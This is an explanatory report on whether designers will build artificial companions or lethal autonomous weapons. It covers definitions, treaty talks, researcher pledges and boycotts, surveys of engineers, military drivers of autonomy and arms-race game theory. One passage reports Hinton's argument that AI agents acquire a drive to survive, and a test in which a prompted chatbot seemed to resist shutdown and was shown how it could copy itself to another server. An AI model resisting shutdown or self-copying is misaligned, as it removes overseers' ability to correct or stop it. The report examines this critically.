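# Artificial companions and artificial soldiers: the ethics of building each, and whether designers would refuse to build killers

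## What is being built, by whom, and what the dispute is about

Artificial agents are systems that sense their surroundings and choose actions to reach goals without step-by-step human direction. People build some as companions, such as Sony's robot dog AIBO and Paro, a furry Japanese robotic seal that hospitals and old people's homes use in therapy. They build others to fight, such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided ship's gun dating from the 1970s that finds incoming missiles and fires at them without a sailor choosing the target.

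Building either kind of machine takes much the same skills. A robot pet has to pick a person out of a camera image, keep track of them across a room and move toward them without falling over. A robot that attacks soldiers needs the same abilities, plus a weapon. Software that can follow a rambling account of somebody's day can also pull names and places out of intercepted messages. People with these skills could therefore build either machine, and the dispute is about which they will build and how much their choice matters. Some argue that designers will choose companions and refuse soldiers, while others argue that militaries will get the soldiers built whoever refuses.

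### Life forms, agents, companions and weapons

Artificial life became a research programme in the late 1980s. Christopher Langton, an American computer scientist, named it and in September 1987 gathered its scattered researchers at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Biologists had only one example of life to study, the carbon-based kind on Earth. Langton wanted to study life as it could be by building it. He proposed that being alive depends on how a thing's parts are organised, not on what they are made of.

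An artificial life form, in this sense, is a made system whose makers want it to behave as living things do: to act for itself, learn, adapt or reproduce. It can take three forms:

- Software. In Tierra, a program that the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote around 1990, short pieces of code copied themselves in a computer's memory with occasional errors. Before long "parasites" appeared, shorter pieces that reproduced by running their neighbours' copying instructions.
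- Robots. Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built Genghis, a six-legged walker that had no central plan of its own movements, only simple rules linking sensors to legs.
- Living matter. In 2020 biologists and computer scientists in the United States assembled "xenobots", moving specks less than a millimetre across, out of frog cells.

Most of the machines in the dispute are better described as "agents" than as "life forms". The Phalanx is an agent, but it was not designed to resemble an animal. AIBO is arguably both. An agent need not be alive or conscious, and nobody has shown that any existing companion or weapon is alive or conscious. Xenobots do consist of living cells, but they are neither companions nor weapons. Whether a machine could one day have moral status, meaning that its interests would count for its own sake, is a separate question.

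An artificial companion is an artificial agent designed to keep a person company and to be liked or loved. Examples include robot pets and companion chatbots. An artificial soldier is an agent designed to fight. In practice, today this means a lethal autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack. It need not look like a soldier. As the Turkish broadcaster A News explained in November 2026, many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote operator decides on the targets, and some autonomous weapons use no AI at all. Autonomous weapons are distinctive because the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

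### How much a human controls

Armies and their critics classify weapons by what a human has to do in each attack, so the same drone, with the same camera and recognition software, can fall into different categories. When a drone is circling above a road full of tanks, the human is "in the loop" if an operator watches the video, marks one tank and sends the drone at it, even if the drone steers itself for the last kilometre. If the software picks the tank and the attack goes ahead unless a watching operator stops it, the human is "on the loop". If nobody is watching, perhaps because the enemy has jammed the radio link, the human is "out of the loop".

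The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US legislature, sets out these degrees as they appear in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It counts "fire and forget" missiles as having a human in the loop, since a person has identified the target before launch, and uses "lethal autonomous weapon" only for weapons with no human in or on the loop. The directive's own glossary has a broader definition, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. This report also uses the broader definition, because nobody approves each attack by these weapons. Supervision can also be limited by time. A ship's crew may have only seconds to deal with a missile, which is why navies let shipboard guns fire by themselves.

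The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not rule out a weapon with no human in or on the loop. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. Judgment here means broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

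The practice may also be changing. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, according to the same document, a human initiates them. The change would therefore move humans from being in the loop to being on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements could be true, depending on which decisions the Pentagon regards as critical.

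States have not agreed on a legal definition of autonomous weapons, though they have come closer to one. In September 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, reached consensus on a non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The text includes what the chair of the expert group called a "working characterization" of such a weapon, which is roughly a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Turkey stated for the record that it regarded the wording as descriptive and as leaving room for other understandings later.

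Small differences in wording can change which weapons a definition covers. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) locates the "definitional core" in the capacity to select a target without a human. A bill in the U.S. Congress refers to weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets, and on a literal reading that "or" would include a weapon that only recognises a tank and then waits for an order. It can also be unclear whether a human or the machine has selected the target, as when soldiers send a drone against tanks in general and leave the software to choose which ones to hit. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the September session, the chair explained that a human choice of category does not take such a system outside the characterization. He contrasted this with a particular formation that the soldiers have identified themselves. Two months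 earlier, Tan (2026) had complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

The chair said that the experts' characterization of an autonomous weapon "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed". The experts had considered proposals that referred to purpose and had not adopted them. Their wording depends on what a system can do, so a robot that its maker meant as a companion can also be an autonomous weapon. If somebody bolts a gun to a robot dog and connects it to the software that already tracks people, the result may fit the characterization, even if the original designer sincerely wanted to make a pet.

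### Three claims that sound like one

Somebody who remarks that designers would rather make friends than killers might mean any of the following:

- Forecast: designers will not build artificial soldiers.
- Moral claim: designers ought not to build them.
- Causal claim: if designers refuse, artificial soldiers will not exist.

These are independent of one another, as a hypothetical case shows. An army wants a drone that picks its own targets, and ten engineers in the country could write the software.

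Suppose first that the drone would only shoot down incoming missiles, and that building it is not wrong. All ten engineers turn the job down anyway because a games company pays better, and the army buys the drone abroad. In this case the forecast was true, but the moral and causal claims were false.

Now suppose the army plans to use the drone on villagers, so building it would be wrong. Nine engineers refuse and one accepts. If he had refused too, the army would have bought a drone from abroad. In this case, only the moral claim is true.

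The final case is the harmless missile-stopping drone again, but with no foreign seller. One of the ten engineers builds it. If all ten had refused, there would have been no drone, so the causal claim is true, but the forecast and the moral claim are false.

The word "designers" is also ambiguous. It can mean most designers or every designer, and an army needs only one competent team. If a hundred teams could do the work, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. So "designers refuse" could describe the profession accurately, and the weapon would still more likely than not get built. Real teams do not decide independently, and a shared professional norm or a law would make them more likely to refuse together. But anyone who relies on this has to explain where the norm or law will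 come from, which takes more than evidence that most engineers are kind.

People can just as easily make the opposite mistake and reason that because someone else will build it, they do no wrong in building it themselves. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. It moves from denying the causal claim to denying the moral claim, at least for the speaker, and that step needs a further premise about what makes an act wrong.

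The claims also depend on different evidence. Designers' past responses to requests from armies are evidence about the forecast. The causal claim depends on facts about supply: how many people have the skills, how much of the work is already public, and whether a refused buyer can go elsewhere. No record of behaviour can settle the moral claim, though facts about what the weapons do to people are relevant to it.

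### Who the designers are

A designer is anyone who decides what an artificial agent is for, whether a researcher, an engineer or the company that employs them. The September text contains little guidance for designers. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped its references to design and development.

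Academic researchers are fairly free to choose their problems, and they can often refuse work with little personal sacrifice. During the Vietnam War, protesters at Columbia University singled out the physics building because five of its professors belonged to Jason, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon. Jason had helped design parts of an "automated battlefield" for Vietnam, which one of the protesters, writing in Common Dreams (2022), regards as a forerunner of today's autonomous weapons. The protesters asked the five to cut their ties with Jason. A professor who did so would presumably have remained a professor. But an academic who withholds their labour by declining all military money may still publish better methods for tracking people in video, which weapons engineers can read.

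The forecast that designers will refuse to build killers is most plausible for consumer firms that make robot pets and companion apps. It is also least informative for them, because they don't make weapons anyway and many will never be asked to. A harder test is whether such a firm would try to stop a customer from arming its product, and whether it could.

General AI companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell broadly capable models to many kinds of customer, and the same model might run a companion app and help a military staff sort through possible targets. Such a company may never build a weapon in the ordinary sense, so refusing means deciding which uses its contracts permit and which requests its model will turn down, and then enforcing those terms. A company that forbids "autonomous weapons" also has to define them. The question of what counts as one came up in the dispute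 between the Pentagon and Anthropic that broke out in February 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that broader definition, a firm that supplied only the software for the middle of the chain would be supplying part of a weapon.

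Arms makers have already decided to make weapons, but they can still refuse to give those weapons a certain degree of autonomy. They might build a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack and decline to build one that doesn't. The distinction is real, but in a machine like the drone above the road it may depend on a software setting that a customer with access to the code could change after delivery.

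In all these places, individuals and the institutions they work for can also make different choices. If an engineer resigns, her colleagues can continue the project, and if a company declines a contract, a competitor can take it. A prediction about individual conscience may not hold for firms, which answer to owners and customers as well as staff.

Military laboratories are the hardest case for the forecast that designers would refuse to build killers. The state employs the designers directly, and a laboratory can hardly turn down its own ministry. A serving officer may have less freedom than a civilian scientist to resign or ask for other work. Senior officials also make much of the decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US directive requires two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve a covered autonomous weapon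 before formal development begins, though the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of "urgent military need". These officials are designers too, because they help decide what the weapon is for, and we can learn very little about them from a forecast based on the tastes of people who build robot pets.

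## The case that designers will not build killers

People who expect designers to refuse to build artificial soldiers give four reasons. Machines are not aggressive unless somebody makes them so. Customers want machines that are helpful and pleasant to have around. Most scientists don't want to make weapons. And an army that good engineers avoid will struggle to build anything that works. Each reason is independent of the others, and some of the people who argue for them best do not accept the prediction that designers will refuse.

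### Aggression has to be put in

In their 2019 *Scientific American* essay "Don't Fear the Terminator", Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that a clever machine wouldn't want to take over the world.

LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, the goal has to come from something other than intelligence. In animals it came from natural selection. Creatures that tried to survive and reproduce left more descendants, so even very simple organisms now have those aims as instincts. Our own ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them dominate their rivals and so breed, which is why people tend to assume that intelligence and the urge to dominate go together. Because AI systems did not evolve this way, LeCun and Zador argue, they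 have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

LeCun and Zador suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, citing two other animals, elephants and orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. The males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate, though no one supposes they are more intelligent than the females. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance at all. These examples show that an animal can be intelligent without wanting to dominate others, but two kinds of animal are too few to establish the claim about testosterone.

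The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly separates intelligence from motive in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science. He thinks people who fear a robot uprising mistakenly picture intelligence as a kind of magic potion that grants wishes and that humans have more of than animals do. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry, 2026) traces the fear to films such as *2001* and *The Terminator*, whose machines acquire a humanlike drive to survive and then resist being switched off.

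LeCun and Zador's argument depends on AI systems not having evolved, so it does not cover artificial life forms that do evolve. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, parasites that he had not written arose through copying errors and competition for space. Someone who breeds artificial creatures by making them compete might likewise get something like aggression without designing it in.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, objects on other grounds. He told Quanta Magazine, for *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will see that it needs to survive. A machine can't finish its task if it is switched off, so almost any task gives it a reason to stay on. Hinton had earlier cited a test in which a chatbot faced with a shutdown seemed to want to survive. But the researchers had instructed it to promote renewable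 energy at all costs, given it an email announcing the shutdown, and spelled out how it might copy itself to a new server, so the test tells us little about what a chatbot would do without such heavy hints. Hinton's reasoning doesn't depend on the test, though, and it shows how harm could come about without anyone designing it.

If LeCun and Zador are right, an artificial soldier needs a builder, but that doesn't mean nobody will build one. They expect someone will. In the same essay they write that AI "almost certainly will" be weaponized, and that at worst it could lead to a world war between armies of superintelligent robots under human command. They meant to reassure readers that machines won't rebel, but they still worried about what people would do with obedient ones.

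A weapon does not need aggression. The Phalanx fires on missiles using a radar, a gun and a rule for deciding what counts as a threat, with no hostility toward them. An army would probably not want an artificial soldier with hostile urges of its own, because it would be harder to stop. To turn a peaceful robot into a soldier, its builder has to add a description of the target and permission to fire, which is a much smaller job than making a machine want to kill. The argument is useful because it places the decision with people, but the forecast that designers will not build killers then depends on what those people want and who is paying them.

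### What buyers want

A family that buys a robot dog wants it to come when called and not to frighten the baby. If it frightens the baby, the family will return it and tell their friends. Anyone who sells machines to the public faces this kind of pressure, and over the years it should favour designers who are good at making machines likeable.

The argument is stronger for AI than for earlier military technologies, because armies used to pay for more of the work. The Pentagon was once the main funder and buyer of technology with military uses, but in AI it is no longer either, according to Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine”?*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. RAND's *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*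 likewise reports that most of the talent and most of the investment in algorithms are in large software companies that earn most of their money outside defence. If civilian customers pay for most of the research, they have considerable influence over what gets improved.

A company may also fear that weapons work would drive those customers away. In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), AI researchers warned that colleagues who built AI weapons might set off a public backlash against the field. A maker of household robots would have more to lose from such a backlash than most companies.

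But armies are buyers too, and they want different things. Families who return frightening robot dogs decide which robot dogs succeed, but they have no say over military drones. Even if the market for companions were many times larger than the market for weapons, some firms would still specialise in weapons. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, describes exponential growth in Pentagon contracts with companies that specialise in AI, particularly since 2020. Palantir, which analyses data, and Anduril, which makes autonomous systems, lead that growth. The Pentagon's whole budget rose by more than 13 per cent to $1 trillion for the fiscal year 2026.

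That leaves the backlash as the only way customers at home could restrain the arms trade, and it looks weak. In a Gallup poll covered in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for use in military conflicts and 39 per cent supported it. Opinion changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was already developing them. A company considering a weapons contract could reasonably conclude that much of the public would forgive it if a rival country were already developing AI weapons. People who tell pollsters they oppose these weapons may also keep buying speakers and phones from a company that supplies them.

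### The open letter and the pledge

The best-known appeal to professional conscience comes from the same 2015 letter, which Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, both professors of AI, announced that July at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories wrote that most chemists and biologists "have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons". They said the same of most AI researchers and AI weapons, and added that these researchers would not like to see other people give the field a bad name by making them.

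The open letter on AI weapons gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a set of criteria and kills them. It does not cover cruise missiles or drones whose human pilots make every targeting decision. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the early signatories and over 11,000 other people, so roughly 13 per cent were specialists. The researchers included 14 current or former presidents of professional bodies in the field. By May 2026 the letter had 34,378 signatories.

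Signatures on that scale from people of that standing are evidence that many researchers find these weapons repugnant. But the signatories warned that if any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable", because autonomous weapons need no rare or expensive raw materials and every significant army could mass-produce them. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They credited chemists and biologists for supporting treaties, not for preventing chemical weapons from existing by refusing to make them.

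The history of chemistry shows that a profession can supply a weapon even when most of its researchers have no interest in building it. Most chemists in 1915 had nothing to do with gas warfare, but Fritz Haber, who later won a Nobel Prize, organised Germany's first large chlorine attack that spring, and the Allies soon found chemists of their own.

Unlike the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits its signatories to take no part in making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone who does. They argue on moral grounds that a machine should not make a decision to kill for which somebody else, or nobody, will be culpable. Their practical argument is that such weapons would destabilise every country by making killing less risky, easier and harder to trace. They call for international laws and say that, until these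 exist, they will hold themselves to a high standard.

The pledge launched in Stockholm with signatures from 2,400 individuals in 90 countries and more than 160 companies and organisations in 36 countries (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). Google DeepMind and Clearpath Robotics signed, as did some of the most influential people in AI, including DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Walsh. Clearpath's co-founder Ryan Gariepy said he hoped governments would instead invest in machines that make people healthier and safer.

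How much the signatories gave up depends on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. Conn's explanation of the term excludes the human-controlled drones of the time and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could therefore build a better Phalanx or a drone that waits for an operator's approval. They could arguably also write the software that finds targets for the operator to approve, although a strict reader might say this supports the development of the forbidden weapons. The pledge includes no procedure for deciding such cases and no penalty for breaking it.

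By August 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures, less than a sixth of the letter's total. The letter came first and got a great deal of publicity, and many of its signatories were members of the public who had no weapons work to give up, so the gap is weak evidence that people would rather ask states for a ban than bind themselves. The signature count also doesn't show how many signatories of the pledge have since turned down a job or a grant because of it, which would be more useful to know.

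### The boycott of KAIST

In one case researchers went further than signing and threatened to withhold their cooperation. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. C4Defence's *Artificial intelligence research centre set up in Korea* listed the centre's four tasks: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and an object-tracking technique. The Korean press gave a more alarming account, saying the centre was joining a global competition to develop autonomous weapons that would search for and eliminate targets without human control.

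In response, Walsh organised a boycott letter signed by more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell. They pledged not to visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to any research project involving it until the university's president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Conn (2018) published the letter on 4 April in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*.

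The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons or "killer robots", using nearly the words the signatories had asked for. They called off the boycott on 9 April, after five days.

This is impressive evidence that academic opinion can move an institution. KAIST depends on foreign contacts, and some of the most famous people in its field had threatened to cut them. But the centre stayed open, and KAIST denied that it had ever intended to build autonomous weapons, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). The boycott therefore stopped nothing unless the denial was false, in which case the researchers had only the president's word that the plans had changed. Walsh accepted that AI has legitimate military uses, such as clearing minefields, so he was not asking the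 university to give up military work.

KAIST has since taken on more of that work. In July 2023 it opened a centre with Hanwha Aerospace to develop self-driving technology for unmanned military vehicles, including ways to find their position when an enemy jams radio signals (The Asia Business Daily, *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*). Two years later it agreed to set up another centre, for autonomous defence systems, with the missile maker LIG Nex1. According to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate*, the university was already running a centre for military swarms, where LIG Nex1 took part in research on combat between mixed teams of humans and unmanned machines and on uses in surveillance and interception. The university's new president praised swarms for making combat more efficient and cheaper.

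KAIST promised the boycotters in 2018 that it would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and none of this clearly breaks that promise. The promise permits a large amount of military autonomy. A vehicle that drives itself over rough ground under jamming does not choose whom to attack, though it contains much of what a designer would need to build one that does.

All of the boycotters were professors, and none worked in South Korea, Russia or Israel. They withheld only visits and joint projects, a small sacrifice, and nobody had asked them to build a weapon. By their own account, Hanwha already made a fully autonomous sentry robot, and Walsh said at the time that the United States, China, Russia and Britain were among the countries developing prototypes. The forecast that no designer would build such weapons had therefore already failed when the boycott began, though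 it was still unclear how many would.

### What researchers tell surveys

Surveys are a better guide to designers' views than petitions, because they also reach people who would never sign one. In 2019, 524 people who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences answered a survey. They overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, objected less to other military work, particularly logistics software, and put little trust in national militaries. These answers support the claim about professional conscience quite directly. But engineers at arms makers have less occasion to publish at such conferences, so they were less likely to be in the sample.

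Aiken and colleagues at CSET looked at industry instead. Employees at Google and Microsoft had protested against Pentagon contracts in 2018, and the researchers wanted to know whether the protesters' views were typical of their profession. In spring 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American AI companies, found through LinkedIn, and received 160 responses. Of the 140 people who said how they felt about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 38 per cent felt positive, nearly 40 per cent felt neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

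Those answers concern Pentagon work in general, much of which has nothing to do with killing. To see whether the purpose mattered, Aiken and colleagues asked different respondents how willing they would be to work on different imaginary contracts. Among those asked about software to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 per cent were willing. Among those asked about augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, 42 per cent were. The direction of the difference fits the conscience argument well, but only 19 people saw the American headset contract, and eight of them were willing. The result shows that engineers become more reluctant as work gets closer to combat. Because a headset is not an autonomous weapon, it doesn't show how many would refuse to build a machine that kills by itself.

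RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, asked about that more directly. Its survey ran from December 2020 to April 2021 and received 1,178 responses. Unlike the other two, it deliberately included engineers at defence contractors, alongside employees of large Silicon Valley companies and graduates of top computer science departments. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* reports that 71 per cent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, but most were comfortable with a wide range of other military uses, including using force to intercept unmanned weapons. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, adds that RAND found more similarities than differences between the three groups.

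This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the forecast, since the dislike of unsupervised killing extends beyond university professors. But the forecast still falls far short, because if everybody answered the question, the 29 per cent who did not report discomfort come to about 340 people, far more than an army needs.

Another problem with all of these percentages is the low response rate. Only 1.1 per cent of the engineers RAND approached replied, and only 4 per cent of those CSET approached, though CSET's later comparison gives its own figures as 164 responses and 1.4 per cent. People with strong feelings about the military, in either direction, may have been more inclined to reply. Aiken and colleagues say they can't tell whether this happened, and describe their results as a first step.

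CSET's survey asked engineers what they would be willing to work on, while RAND's asked what made them comfortable. CSET suggests that its question comes closer to measuring behaviour, but willingness to work on a hypothetical contract is still an attitude. When Aiken and colleagues asked what people would do if their employer bid for such a contract, the most common response to the battlefield projects was to avoid working on them. Resigning, protesting and speaking out publicly were among the least common responses across all the projects. An engineer who quietly moves to another team has acted on their conscience, but the company will presumably give the work to somebody else.

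Many engineers would not know they had anything to refuse. Only 17 per cent of respondents to CSET's question on funding said they always knew who was paying for their projects. Just over half of those asked had at some point worked for an organisation with Pentagon contracts, and they felt more positive about such work. The experience may have reassured them, or people who disliked the idea may have avoided those employers. CSET did find that worries about the Pentagon had affected some people's decisions about where to work. If that sorting is common, the engineers at arms makers will be the ones who object least, and a survey of the whole profession will overstate how many engineers are likely to refuse an army's work.

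### Scarce talent

The last reason for the forecast is that 71 per cent discomfort is enough to hinder a weapons programme, even if not everybody refuses. If few people can build a reliable autonomous weapon and most of them would rather do something else, the programme will run late, cost more and perhaps fail.

The Pentagon has acted as if refusal by designers could harm it. In 2015 it opened an innovation unit with offices in Silicon Valley, and in 2016 it set up an advisory board under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, to bring in the best of the technology industry. RAND reported concern that the Pentagon was badly placed to recruit top AI talent from American companies. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

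Still, the cost depends on how many people a project needs, and the number can be small. The KAIST centre that provoked the boycott had 25 researchers from the university, plus some from Hanwha, and according to C4Defence the company hoped to finish all four of its tasks within the year. The tasks fell short of a complete weapon, but the plan gives some idea of the scale on which a military customer works. American contracts don't show a general shortage either. Aiken and colleagues cite an analysis of federal contracting from 2016 to 2020 that found no systematic divide between Silicon Valley and Washington, and the growth that the Brennan Center describes has continued since.

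Willingness can also change with events. Among CSET's respondents who felt positive about Pentagon work, 40 per cent said that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it. Only 9 per cent of those who felt negative said so. A war scare might therefore change few objectors' minds but still lead everyone else to do more work for the military.

If the people most worried about civilians stay away from weapons work, it goes to people who worry less. The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, a reply to the 2015 letter, urges researchers to work on autonomous weapons partly so that the weapons behave more ethically. Some engineers evidently think similarly, since the CSET respondents who felt positive about Pentagon work listed the chance to influence the Pentagon as one of its attractions. Refusals would certainly leave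 the army with less scrupulous engineers, but they would reduce its skill only if the engineers who refuse are hard to replace. The survey percentages don't show whether they are.

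## The case that militaries will have them built anyway

An army needs only one willing team, so refusal has to be nearly universal to prevent a weapon. Suppose 20 organisations in the world could build a useful autonomous weapon, and each has a 95 per cent chance of abstaining, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them abstain is 0.95 to the power of 20, about 36 per cent.

Suppose 20 organisations could each build an artificial soldier, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of abstaining. The chance that at least one builds the weapon is about 64 per cent, even though each is very reluctant. For a 90 per cent chance that all 20 abstain, each would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of abstaining. If they all face the same choice a year later, still with a 95 per cent chance each, the chance that they all abstain both times is about 13 per cent.

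The calculation assumes that the 20 organisations decide independently, and a shared norm would change that. Suppose a norm against these weapons has a 90 per cent chance of holding and a 10 per cent chance of collapsing, and that each organisation abstains with probability 0.99 if it holds and 0.59 if it collapses. Each is still 95 per cent likely to abstain overall, since 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. But the chance that all of them abstain rises to about 0.9 × 0.99^20, or 74 per cent, twice what it was. If the norm collapses, however, about eight of the 20 will build the weapons. Anyone who hopes that refusal will work should therefore care more about how firmly the norm holds than about how reluctant the average engineer is.

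Governments also try to ensure that no single refusal can stop them. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026), President Trump ordered national security agencies to buy AI from many suppliers, adapt commercial and open-source systems, and develop their own where commercial ones won't do. They must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system that American forces depend on. The order came about four months after the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began. Similarly, CSIS wants the US military to own the software that coordinates its drones, so that a chief executive's decision can't interrupt it.

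### Why armies want autonomy

The most pressing reason is jamming. The operator of a small attack drone steers it by radio using video from its camera, and an enemy can cut off both the video and the commands by transmitting enough noise on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, most drones then drift off course or fall out of the sky. Hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can also break the radio link.

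One remedy for jamming is software that tracks a target the operator has marked and flies the last stretch by itself, so a human still chooses the target. But if the jamming starts ten kilometres short of the target, the operator can't mark anything. The drone must then either abandon the attack or find a target on its own, and an army that wants the attack to succeed has a practical reason to let the drone choose.

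Both sides in Ukraine also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio noise doesn't affect the cable, and the operator stays in control. This reduces the pressure for autonomy but doesn't remove it, because the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Another reason is reaction time. A missile travelling at 700 metres a second covers seven kilometres in ten seconds, and a sailor who has to notice it, identify it and approve a shot may use up most of that time. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the American officers who revised the Pentagon's targeting doctrine in April 2026 wrote that the speed of future warfare, together with adversaries' progress in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

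The argument from speed is convincing for incoming missiles, but less so for a drone hunting a parked lorry, which will probably still be there in a minute. In that case the hurry comes mostly from the number of targets a headquarters wants to process. *Killing By Code*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, cites an estimate that the Maven Smart System, American targeting software that NATO has also bought, could let a small force make 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds per decision. Twenty people sharing the work would have 72 seconds per decision, so an army with enough staff could slow down.

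Cost is a reason to use drones, but not in itself a reason to make them autonomous, because a cheap drone can still have a human pilot. CSIS reports that rescuing the two crew members of an American F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026 took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. A drone has no crew to rescue, and it can also be cheap enough to use in huge numbers. In October 2025, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities and only 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

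Autonomy becomes attractive when an army has more drones than people to fly them. A typical strike by one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, by CSIS's count: a pilot, an operator watching the sensors, an engineer preparing the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. A thousand such strikes at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people, and CSIS concludes that "software is the only way out".

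However, only one person in that crew makes the decision to attack. Software could take over the flying, the navigation and most of the watching while leaving that decision to the commander. The shortage of operators therefore justifies automating those tasks, but it justifies a lethal autonomous weapon only when there are too many attacks for the available commanders to approve, or when they can't communicate with the drones.

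Militaries also fear that their rivals will build autonomous weapons first. Senior Pentagon officials have said that the United States "may be compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. Britain's 2025 defence review, as quoted by Drone Wars UK, warned that the country's competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". Unlike jamming or a shortage of pilots, this reason depends on what another state does or is expected to do.

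### Two games that rivals might be playing

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two quite different models of this rivalry. In both, two states must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. In each cell of the tables below, the left number shows how good the result is for State A and the right number shows how good it is for State B, with higher numbers being better.

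**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B abstains, state A gets 4 by building and 3 by abstaining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by abstaining. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had abstained. Promises don't help unless something enforces them, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it trusted the other completely.

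**Stag hunt**

| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A still does better by building if B builds, but if B abstains, A gets 4 by abstaining and only 3 by building. Mutual restraint is stable because neither state gains by breaking it alone. Mutual building is also stable, so the states could end up with either.

Which one they get depends on trust. Let p be the probability A assigns to B abstaining. A's expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from abstaining and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from building. Abstaining is better only if p is more than one half. So even a state that would prefer a world without these weapons will build them if it thinks its rival probably will.

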